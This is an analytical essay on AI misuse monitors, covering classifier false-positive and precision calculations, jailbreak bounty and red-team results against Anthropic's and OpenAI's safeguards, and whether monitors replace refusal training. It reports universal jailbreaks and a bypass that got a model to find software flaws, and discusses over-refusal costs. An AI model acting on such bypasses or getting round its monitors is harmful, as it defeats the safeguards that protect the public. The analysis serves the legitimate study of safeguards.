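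For the second system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of model, since the same monitor adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive one. Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. These two rates measure different things:

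- **The 0.38-point rise:** Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai and compared refusals with and without the monitor. The rise amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that it was not statistically significant. The monitor covered only chemical weapons.
- **The 0.05% rate:** Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores exchanges without acting on them. The rate is the share of all queries that it flagged, including any that were really harmful. This monitor covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

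A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per conversation tends to be higher than a rate per query. The earlier sample was also too small to measure such a low rate, since 0.05% of 5,000 conversations is only two or three.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by measuring four designs in the same way, including their own version of the older one:

| Design | Computing (older design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
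|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

On this measure, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, much less than 87%. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The saving in computing is better supported. If the older design added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports. The comparison is imperfect because the four systems guarded different models, whose users may have asked different things.

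A low average rate of false alarms can hide much higher rates for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that the first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a doctoral-level test. Suppose one query in a thousand on a chat service resembles the harder questions. Flagging 26% of them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, yet a research chemist might find the service almost unusable. On more ordinary chemistry questions from WildChat, the monitor blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% the model itself refused. Larger classifiers generally did better on difficult questions, so some of these mistakes come from a lack of knowledge that developers can correct.

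These refusal rates are also low because Constitutional Classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon, whereas refusal training covers fraud, harassment, weapons and much else. The figures show that a monitor can keep refusals low within a chosen field, but not that it could do so across everything refusal training covers.

### Attempts to break the monitors

A monitor's low cost matters only if it blocks what it should. Anthropic has tested this mainly by paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field.

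The 2024 prototype withstood most attacks in testing. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying to break it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, this version refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a monitor that customers would accept would perform.

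In tests on automatically generated jailbreaks, the more practical version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during that week, though in normal use it could update them as attacks appeared.

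In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the second-generation system and no universal jailbreak. This is the best result of the four designs, but a second serious weakness would have doubled the rate to about 0.010 per 1,000 attempts, slightly worse than the cascade without a probe. Paid testing can also miss weaknesses. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the cascade, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

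A monitor can fail even when its classifier judges text correctly. During tests of the prototype, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A developer can also fail to switch the monitor on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in which the biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with Anthropic's contractors. Refusal training is part of the weights, so a developer can't accidentally leave it out of one route to the model.

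### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate monitor will be wrong about most of what it flags if very few exchanges are harmful. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful exchanges, about the rate at which the first system stopped automated jailbreaks, and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
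- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 flagged exchanges are harmful, or 1.9%. Statisticians call this share the monitor's precision. If π is the proportion of exchanges that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Precision depends heavily on π. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, rather than 100, precision would be about 66%. In a test set where half the examples are harmful, it would be 99.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a high score on a measure that depends on precision is weak evidence of how well a monitor will perform in use.

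The example also shows why developers can treat the overall flag rate as a rough false-positive rate. The 5,095 alarms are 0.051% of all exchanges, almost the same as the 0.05% of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags.

How much 5,000 false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with flagged exchanges. If the monitor blocks one answer or uses a fallback, it briefly inconveniences 5,000 people and stops 95 harmful answers. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would be wrong about 98% of the time. Staff could read the flagged exchanges first, which would take about 425 hours at five minutes each. A large company could manage that. But the probe passes 5.5% of exchanges, or 550,000, to the second stage. Reading those would take nearly 46,000 hours, so the second stage has to be automatic.

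Repeated alarms from one account may show only that the user works in a field where the classifier is more prone to error, because false positives cluster by subject. A chemist working on an ordinary problem could set off the monitor several times in an afternoon. If false positives occurred at random, a user with 100 exchanges would have only about a one in 800 chance of setting it off twice or more by mistake. The developer needs to know something about the user, or read the exchanges, to tell whether the alarms are false.

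## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards

A monitor's false alarms mostly affect people in a few professions, so a developer that knew who its users were could relax the monitor for some and keep it strict for everyone else. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved customers, whom Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of these classifiers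 switched off.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the closest AI equivalent to Fleming and Campbell's experiment, which ran the same cars with and without their emission controls. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers aren't triggered, and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they are. When the company set the classifiers to block hacking requests with no fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on those requests.

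Fleming and Campbell also retuned each engine after disabling its controls, whereas Anthropic changed nothing inside the model. Any difference between Fable and Mythos therefore comes from the monitor alone, and the comparison doesn't measure the drawbacks of the refusal training that both products share. Mythos 5 still has some safeguards. Anthropic gave it to security customers without the cybersecurity classifiers, and planned to remove only the biology and chemistry classifiers for biologists.

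### A cautious launch

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In biology they blocked almost everything. Anthropic's earlier monitors had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on this approach because well-funded groups might want help with dangerous research outside that set, and because models had become much better at practical scientific work.

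One of the company's own tests illustrates the second reason. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with an expert in plant disease. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise, which is what Anthropic feared it might do for someone designing a weapon. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its formal threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore based the broad biology block more on its own judgement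 than on the model having plainly exceeded a written limit.

What happened to a flagged request depended on the product. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and a notice told the user so. For developers who built their own software on the model, the default was a block with a stated reason, and they had to set up the fallback themselves. The same classifier decision could therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer but stall a developer's program.

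Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to both models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. This was another drawback of monitoring, since some businesses don't want a supplier to store their data. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported sharp criticism of the filters, the price and the storage rule.

### Did the monitor make the release possible?

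The launch closely fits the pattern of enabled release. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, from the public and set a condition that Fable 5 later met. The company continued to withhold the version without the extra classifiers.

Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks, so Anthropic can't have released the June model because it was less dangerous than the April one. A shortage of computing capacity may well have contributed to the delay. Mythos 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure it could meet demand. But a shortage can't explain why only a few customers could have Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 and sold at the same price.

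Anthropic wrote in August that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By that account, the broad classifiers allowed an earlier release, and more accurate ones might eventually have allowed the release anyway.

This affects how to count the monitor's cost. A commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that users annoyed by fallbacks were comparing Fable with the wrong product. Most of them could never have had Mythos. Without Fable they would have used Opus 4.8 for everything. Suppose Fable's answers are better than those of Opus by an average amount G, and a share q of a user's work falls back to Opus. Then

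gain from the release = (1 − q)G

cost of the monitor = qG

If q is 5%, the gain is 19 times the loss. For a biologist in June 2026, q was close to 100%, so the release was worth almost nothing. The argument also weakens if Anthropic could safely have launched with narrower classifiers, because the biologist would then have lost access that Anthropic could have provided.

### Limits that users could not see

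Anthropic at first handled requests for help developing leading language models differently from other requests. The original system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, mentioned interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness at this work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the launch and quotes Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic said that recent models could speed up their own development, and that it was concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It admitted that it was unsure how severe these risks were.

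Unlike the other safeguards, these interventions didn't pass the request to another model or notify the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology and its explanation to *Wired* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, and it covers work such as building pre-training software, connecting large numbers of chips for training and designing those chips. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argues that a classifier also stops the developers most willing to break those terms. Willison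 wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

The hidden limit resembled detuning more than exhaust treatment, because it made Fable itself perform worse, though only on selected requests. It also did more harm than its low rate would indicate. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the limit had applied, the question was badly worded, or the model was not capable of a better one. Anyone comparing models for this kind of work could have drawn the wrong conclusion. With a visible fallback, the user at least knows to try another model.

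### Export controls and a stricter classifier

The day after that change, the US government applied export controls to both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its classifiers and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

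Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

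This seems a poor trade-off on Anthropic's own evidence. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so attackers lose little while programmers get more false positives. But Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor. It also reports that the government's AI testing centre examined the old and new classifiers and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

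On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. It cleared this version first because it knew who the users would be. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model became available again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

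This looks like a second enabled release, this time with a government deciding whether the monitor was good enough. It is weaker evidence than the first because Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks and computing power for joint research, any of which may have influenced the decision.

For most customers, the suspension also disrupted more sessions than the classifiers did. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If someone used it equally every day, a 5% fallback rate would take 380 days to affect as many sessions as the suspension cancelled. A developer that relies on a monitor to sell a model risks losing the whole product if a regulator loses confidence in the monitor.

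### Loosening the classifiers

Anthropic spent the following months reducing false positives, and published a figure for each of three main revisions:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | New cybersecurity classifiers with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
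| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

The August revision helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still barred dual-use work.

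Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it said the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is accurate, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because many of them come from researchers whose requests the classifier still blocks.

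Total fallbacks must have fallen by less in either case, since the August revision left the cybersecurity classifiers alone. If biology caused a share b of all fallbacks in a product, the total would fall by

0.85 × b

For example, total fallbacks would drop by about 43% in a product where biology caused half of them, but by only 8.5% where it caused a tenth. The drop would presumably be much larger in a general chat app, where many people ask about their health, than in Claude Code.

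The September figure reflects both better classification and a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software flaws, the main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. It was still not allowed to write code to exploit those flaws. Requests for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, and for finding flaws in compiled programs also still fell back to Opus. Anthropic relaxed the rule even though the new version matched or exceeded Mythos 5 at cybersecurity tasks in the company's internal tests.

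A more accurate classifier meets the same limit with less burden on users, as the catalytic converter did for cars, whereas permitting more kinds of request changes the limit itself. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate these two effects, so it is only a rough guide to how much the technology improved.

The November figure comes from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which also reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as those on the previous model. The three reductions can't be multiplied to find an overall improvement since June, because one counts biology fallbacks, another cybersecurity interventions per programming session, and the third blocked requests.

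Users may also have lost less when a biology request was flagged, because by August those requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests in most of the company's products still went to Opus 4.8 in November.

### Sessions and single exchanges

The launch figure of 5% looks a hundred times worse than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an earlier monitor, but the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of queries. If each exchange has a chance p of causing a fallback, a session of n exchanges has at least one with probability

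1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to equal 5%, p would have to be about 0.5% in sessions of ten exchanges and about 0.05% in sessions of a hundred. The Fable classifiers might therefore have fired on single exchanges about as often as the earlier monitor, or ten times as often, depending on session length. They also covered a much wider range of content, so matching the earlier monitor's rate would have been an achievement.

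Session averages matter more to someone running an agent than to someone with a quick question. The blogger cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that one long agent run can include hundreds of steps and still count as a single session. If p is 0.05%, a job of 1,000 exchanges has about a 40% chance of at least one fallback. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 for this kind of long, unsupervised work.

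Fallbacks cluster by subject, as refusals do, so the risk for a given job could be much higher or lower than average. A single fallback does limited damage if Opus answers one step and Fable continues, but if the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the job can stop.

### The cost in test scores

Anthropic gave a more direct measure of how much the monitor lowers performance when it published scores for both versions of the September model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity classifiers firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

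If a share q of the tasks fell back, and Mythos would have scored m on those tasks while Opus 4.8 scored o, then

gap = q(m − o)

If fallbacks to Opus explain the whole gap, they must have affected at least 5.1% of tasks, and the share would be that low only if Mythos would have solved every affected task and Opus solved none. If Opus scored 30 points lower than Mythos on those tasks, which seems more realistic, the share would be 17%. Hard programming tasks may therefore trigger the classifiers much more often than the average session does.

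Chance could also explain some or all of the gap. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific work. If the programming test is about as noisy, two runs of the same system could easily differ by 5 points. On the science test in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference well within the standard error. The gap may be smaller there because the classifiers have improved or because science tasks trigger them less often.

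Without a score for Mythos, outside testers can't measure the model itself, only a mixture of Fable and Opus. After Fable 5 returned in July, some users thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The company could tell that these fallbacks had lowered the score, but not how Fable would have done on those tasks.

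The public results for Terminal-Bench-Science have the same problem. Fable 5 scored 21.4% and Opus 5 scored 30.0%. Anthropic notes that fallbacks probably lowered Fable's benchmark results, but Opus 5 was also the newer model and may have been better at these tasks. Other tests make the effect look larger than it would be for most users. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, although in Anthropic's own apps Opus would normally have taken over.

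Anthropic's November comparison gives cybersecurity and protein design scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. For example, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a hacking test in which each company uses its own tasks. A tester with access only to Fable can't check such a score or find out how dangerous the model would be if its classifiers failed.

Passing a request to a less capable fallback model reduces what an attacker could learn, but the fallback may be easier to attack. Paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the September model happened while Opus, the fallback, was answering.

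### Access for professionals

Anthropic's remedy for people whose work the classifiers block is to verify them. Its first scheme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5 to organisations that protect widely used software. Two larger schemes accept applications:

- **The Cyber Verification Program** is for security teams doing defensive work. In September 2026 it offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and by November applicants could also ask for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.
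- **The Life Sciences Verification Program** is for people in biological and medical research. It offers Mythos with classifiers designed to allow professional research, while the safeguards in other fields stay on. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

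Through verification, Anthropic can learn who is making a dual-use request and why, which it often can't determine from the text alone. Misuse should be rarer among people whose employer and purpose the company has checked, so relaxing the classifier for them should reduce safety less than relaxing it for everyone.

Some defenders can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model would power Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer gets the results but can't freely instruct the model, which leaves less room for misuse. The announcement also included a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

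The monitor's restrictions still fall mostly on professionals who haven't been verified. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was negotiating with the government to include more partners at home and abroad. A virologist outside the US could pay the same price as other Fable customers but have most questions about viruses answered by Opus.

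## Whether monitors replace restrictions inside the model

Anthropic loosened the monitor in the months after it launched Claude Fable 5. A monitor would be replacing restrictions inside the model if a developer loosened those restrictions and relied on the monitor to stop the additional harmful answers.

Suppose the model answers a share p of harmful requests, and the monitor misses a share q of those answers. The share of harmful requests that gets through is

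p × q

This is the earlier formula, (1 − r)(1 − m), written in terms of failures instead of successes. If the model answers 5% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 2% of the answers, 0.1% get through. To keep the total at 0.1%, a looser model needs a better monitor:

| Harmful requests the model answers (p) | Answers the monitor can miss (q) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% (no refusals) | 0.1% |

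Lowering the monitor's threshold would reduce q but block more harmless exchanges. If the model refuses a share a of harmless requests, and the monitor wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, the share of harmless requests that fail is

a + f(1 − a)

Cutting over-refusal from 3% to 1% achieves almost nothing if the monitor's false positives rise from 0.05% to 2%. Replacing restrictions inside the model with a monitor is therefore worthwhile only if the monitor distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better than the model does.

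### When one request defeats both safeguards

Multiplying a general miss rate by p assumes that the model and the monitor make mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, for example, the model might answer 50, and the monitor might miss 20 if it had to judge answers to all 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about one harmful answer gets through. But if the 20 the monitor would miss are all among the 50 the model answers, 20 get through. The monitor then misses 40% of the answers the model actually gives, even though its miss rate in a test on harmful exchanges in general would be 2%.

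With that much overlap, refusal training adds nothing, because the monitor alone would let through the same 20 requests. The developer could relax that training without causing more harm, but the harm would already be 20 times what the developer had calculated.

OpenAI tries to limit the overlap by training its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, with the monitor off, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe biology prompts. In a separate test, the monitor missed 5.2% of harmful biology exchanges and 19.4% of harmful cybersecurity exchanges. Multiplying the two biology figures suggests that both safeguards would fail roughly 0.3% of the time, but the tests used different prompts and the monitor's test was deliberately difficult.

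Jailbreaks are the most likely cause of overlap, since an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past every safeguard. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best one let the model solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as its normal score of 83.6%. Refusal training therefore stopped almost nothing (p was close to 100%), and protection against this attack depended on the monitor. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

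The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more success against the complete system. In every round of testing it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and some worked on long hacking tasks. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, so a real attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

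### OpenAI's refusals with the monitor off

OpenAI's monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity has two stages. A fast classifier picks out exchanges on those subjects, then a model trained to reason about safety rules decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI also publishes how its models respond without this monitor, which is the test most likely to reveal displacement. The table combines the GPT-5.6 results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

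| Model | Unsafe answers to severe biology prompts | Unsafe answers to dual-use prompts | Harmless biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over-refusal almost disappeared while unsafe answers became somewhat more common. The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest hint that monitors are replacing restrictions inside the model, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also the first of these models with classifiers that read its activations. If the monitor had missed 5.2% of harmful answers for both models, the share of severe requests getting through would have risen from 0.22% to 0.30%. To keep that share at 0.22%, the monitor would have had to miss only 3.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful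 answers.

OpenAI described the 1.5-point rise in unsafe answers as a slight regression, and it could be chance if the test set was small. OpenAI had also added training examples that targeted earlier models' weaknesses in both refusal and over-refusal, which explains the fall in over-refusal more directly than the new activation classifiers do. Most of that fall came one model earlier, with GPT-5.5, before OpenAI added the classifiers.

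Then GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. The share of severe prompts that got unsafe answers fell to 0.2%, while over-refusal rose by about one percentage point. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI considers less dangerous at hacking, had the same 0.2% rate and refused 3.6% of harmless prompts. OpenAI is layering monitors on top of refusals, since a developer replacing refusals with monitors would have little reason to strengthen refusals in both models.

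The results for cybersecurity are less clear. On a scale where 1 means every response was safe, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on prompts from ordinary chats (0.970 versus 0.983) but higher in tests based on real work by AI agents (0.997 versus 0.985). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were designed to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement, although half came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

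These results show that OpenAI kept investing in refusal training after adding a more advanced monitor. OpenAI already used topic classifiers with GPT-5.5 and earlier models, so the results don't cover refusals from before it had any monitor.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. In cybersecurity, the stricter setting rules out most of the dual-use help the model normally gives. Monitoring can therefore lead OpenAI to tighten the restrictions inside the model for a particular user rather than remove them.

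Astra's launch also has features of enabled release. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks, then decided that its improved safeguards were sufficient. But those safeguards included stronger refusals as well as monitors, so the release can't be attributed to monitoring alone.

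### An early model that rarely refused

In October 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused more often in similar conditions. With the full safeguards on, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused.

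If monitors were replacing restrictions inside the model, an outside observer would see a model that refuses less while its monitor still stops the harmful requests. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI supplied one that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers, and released the model on 17 November.

The quick repair suggests the change was accidental. If OpenAI had deliberately left this work to the monitor, it would have had little reason to restore the refusals. The case therefore counts as layering, though only because someone ran the right test. Ordinary users could not have noticed that the model had stopped refusing, because the monitor blocked the same requests. A developer that tested only the finished product could come to depend on its monitor without deciding to.

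### What vetted users can unlock

OpenAI has deliberately loosened restrictions for some customers. In August 2026 it reorganised Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, into two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitor's cybersecurity blocks.
- **Daybreak Red** gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training to improve its security skills and make it refuse less.

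OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company checks applicants' identities, limits them to approved uses and keeps monitoring their accounts. From September the company required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make approved accounts harder for attackers to take over.

Comparing the tiers shows which restrictions are in the monitor and which are in the model. Each figure is the share of tasks or requests completed:

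| Type of work | Sol, normal access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | not given |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | not given |
| Advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The monitor was the main restriction on the first two kinds of work. Switching it off made almost no difference for the advanced requests because Sol itself still refused them, so OpenAI had to train a different model. GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern. Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate for exploit code from 2.4% to 92%, but Astra completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests.

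Because the restrictions in the first two rows are in the monitor, OpenAI can lift them for vetted defenders without training another model. OpenAI describes these restrictions as an addition to the model's trained refusals. They also cover some dual-use biology, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The monitor would have replaced a restriction inside the model only if OpenAI had trained an earlier model to refuse the same work and later dropped that training. Otherwise, the monitor has let OpenAI avoid adding an internal restriction, which is a weaker effect.

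OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less than the model it came from, which makes it a clearer case of loosening. But the new safeguard is a check on the customer, not a monitor on the output. OpenAI also confined the change to a special version, whereas General Motors retuned the engines in the cars it sold to the public. GPT-5.6-Cyber is closest to enabled release, because approved defenders can use a model that OpenAI doesn't offer to everyone.

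The company has since taken a similar approach. *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a successor, released in November, which OpenAI trained to stay within the limits a security researcher sets. This replaces part of a broad refusal with a narrower internal restriction on how far the model may go in an authorised task. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a research model that only trusted organisations can use. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further, and gave it the same safety training outside biology. A separate programme gives vetted life-science organisations more help with dual-use biology from OpenAI's main models, while still blocking the most dangerous requests.

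### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has mostly loosened the monitor, not the model, for its vetted customers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two November products are still the same model, and that Mythos just has more permissive safeguards.

When Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return the next day, it described its approach of layering safeguards as "defense in depth". The safeguards included training the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers that block exchanges as they happen, and later analysis of misuse patterns.

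Anthropic's coding tests, which are stronger evidence than a policy statement, also suggest that monitors aren't replacing refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both malicious and harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.6, even though Anthropic already ran monitors on other models. If Anthropic were using monitors so that its models could refuse less, both rates should have fallen. However, Sonnet models are less capable than Fable models, so the result doesn't settle what happened to Fable's refusals. Fable 5 remains a case in which layered safeguards made release possible.

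Google's practice is harder to classify. Research on probes for its Gemini models informed monitors that Google now runs on public versions. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, which covered each company's whole service, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all clearly harmful prompts and few ordinary ones. Either a well-trained model or a more permissive model with a good monitor could produce that result. To show that monitors are replacing restrictions inside Gemini, someone would need to compare successive models with the probes switched off.

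### Complaints, competition and better training

Developers can also loosen refusals for reasons unrelated to monitors. Security professionals have complained about refusals for some time, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI cites such complaints as a reason for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Researchers had met persistent refusals from its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

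Competition makes complaints more effective, since dissatisfied customers can switch to a model that refuses less. This would plausibly push developers to reduce over-refusal whether or not they had a monitor. But the effect of competition is hard to separate from the effect of complaints, because a developer may respond to the same customer for both reasons.

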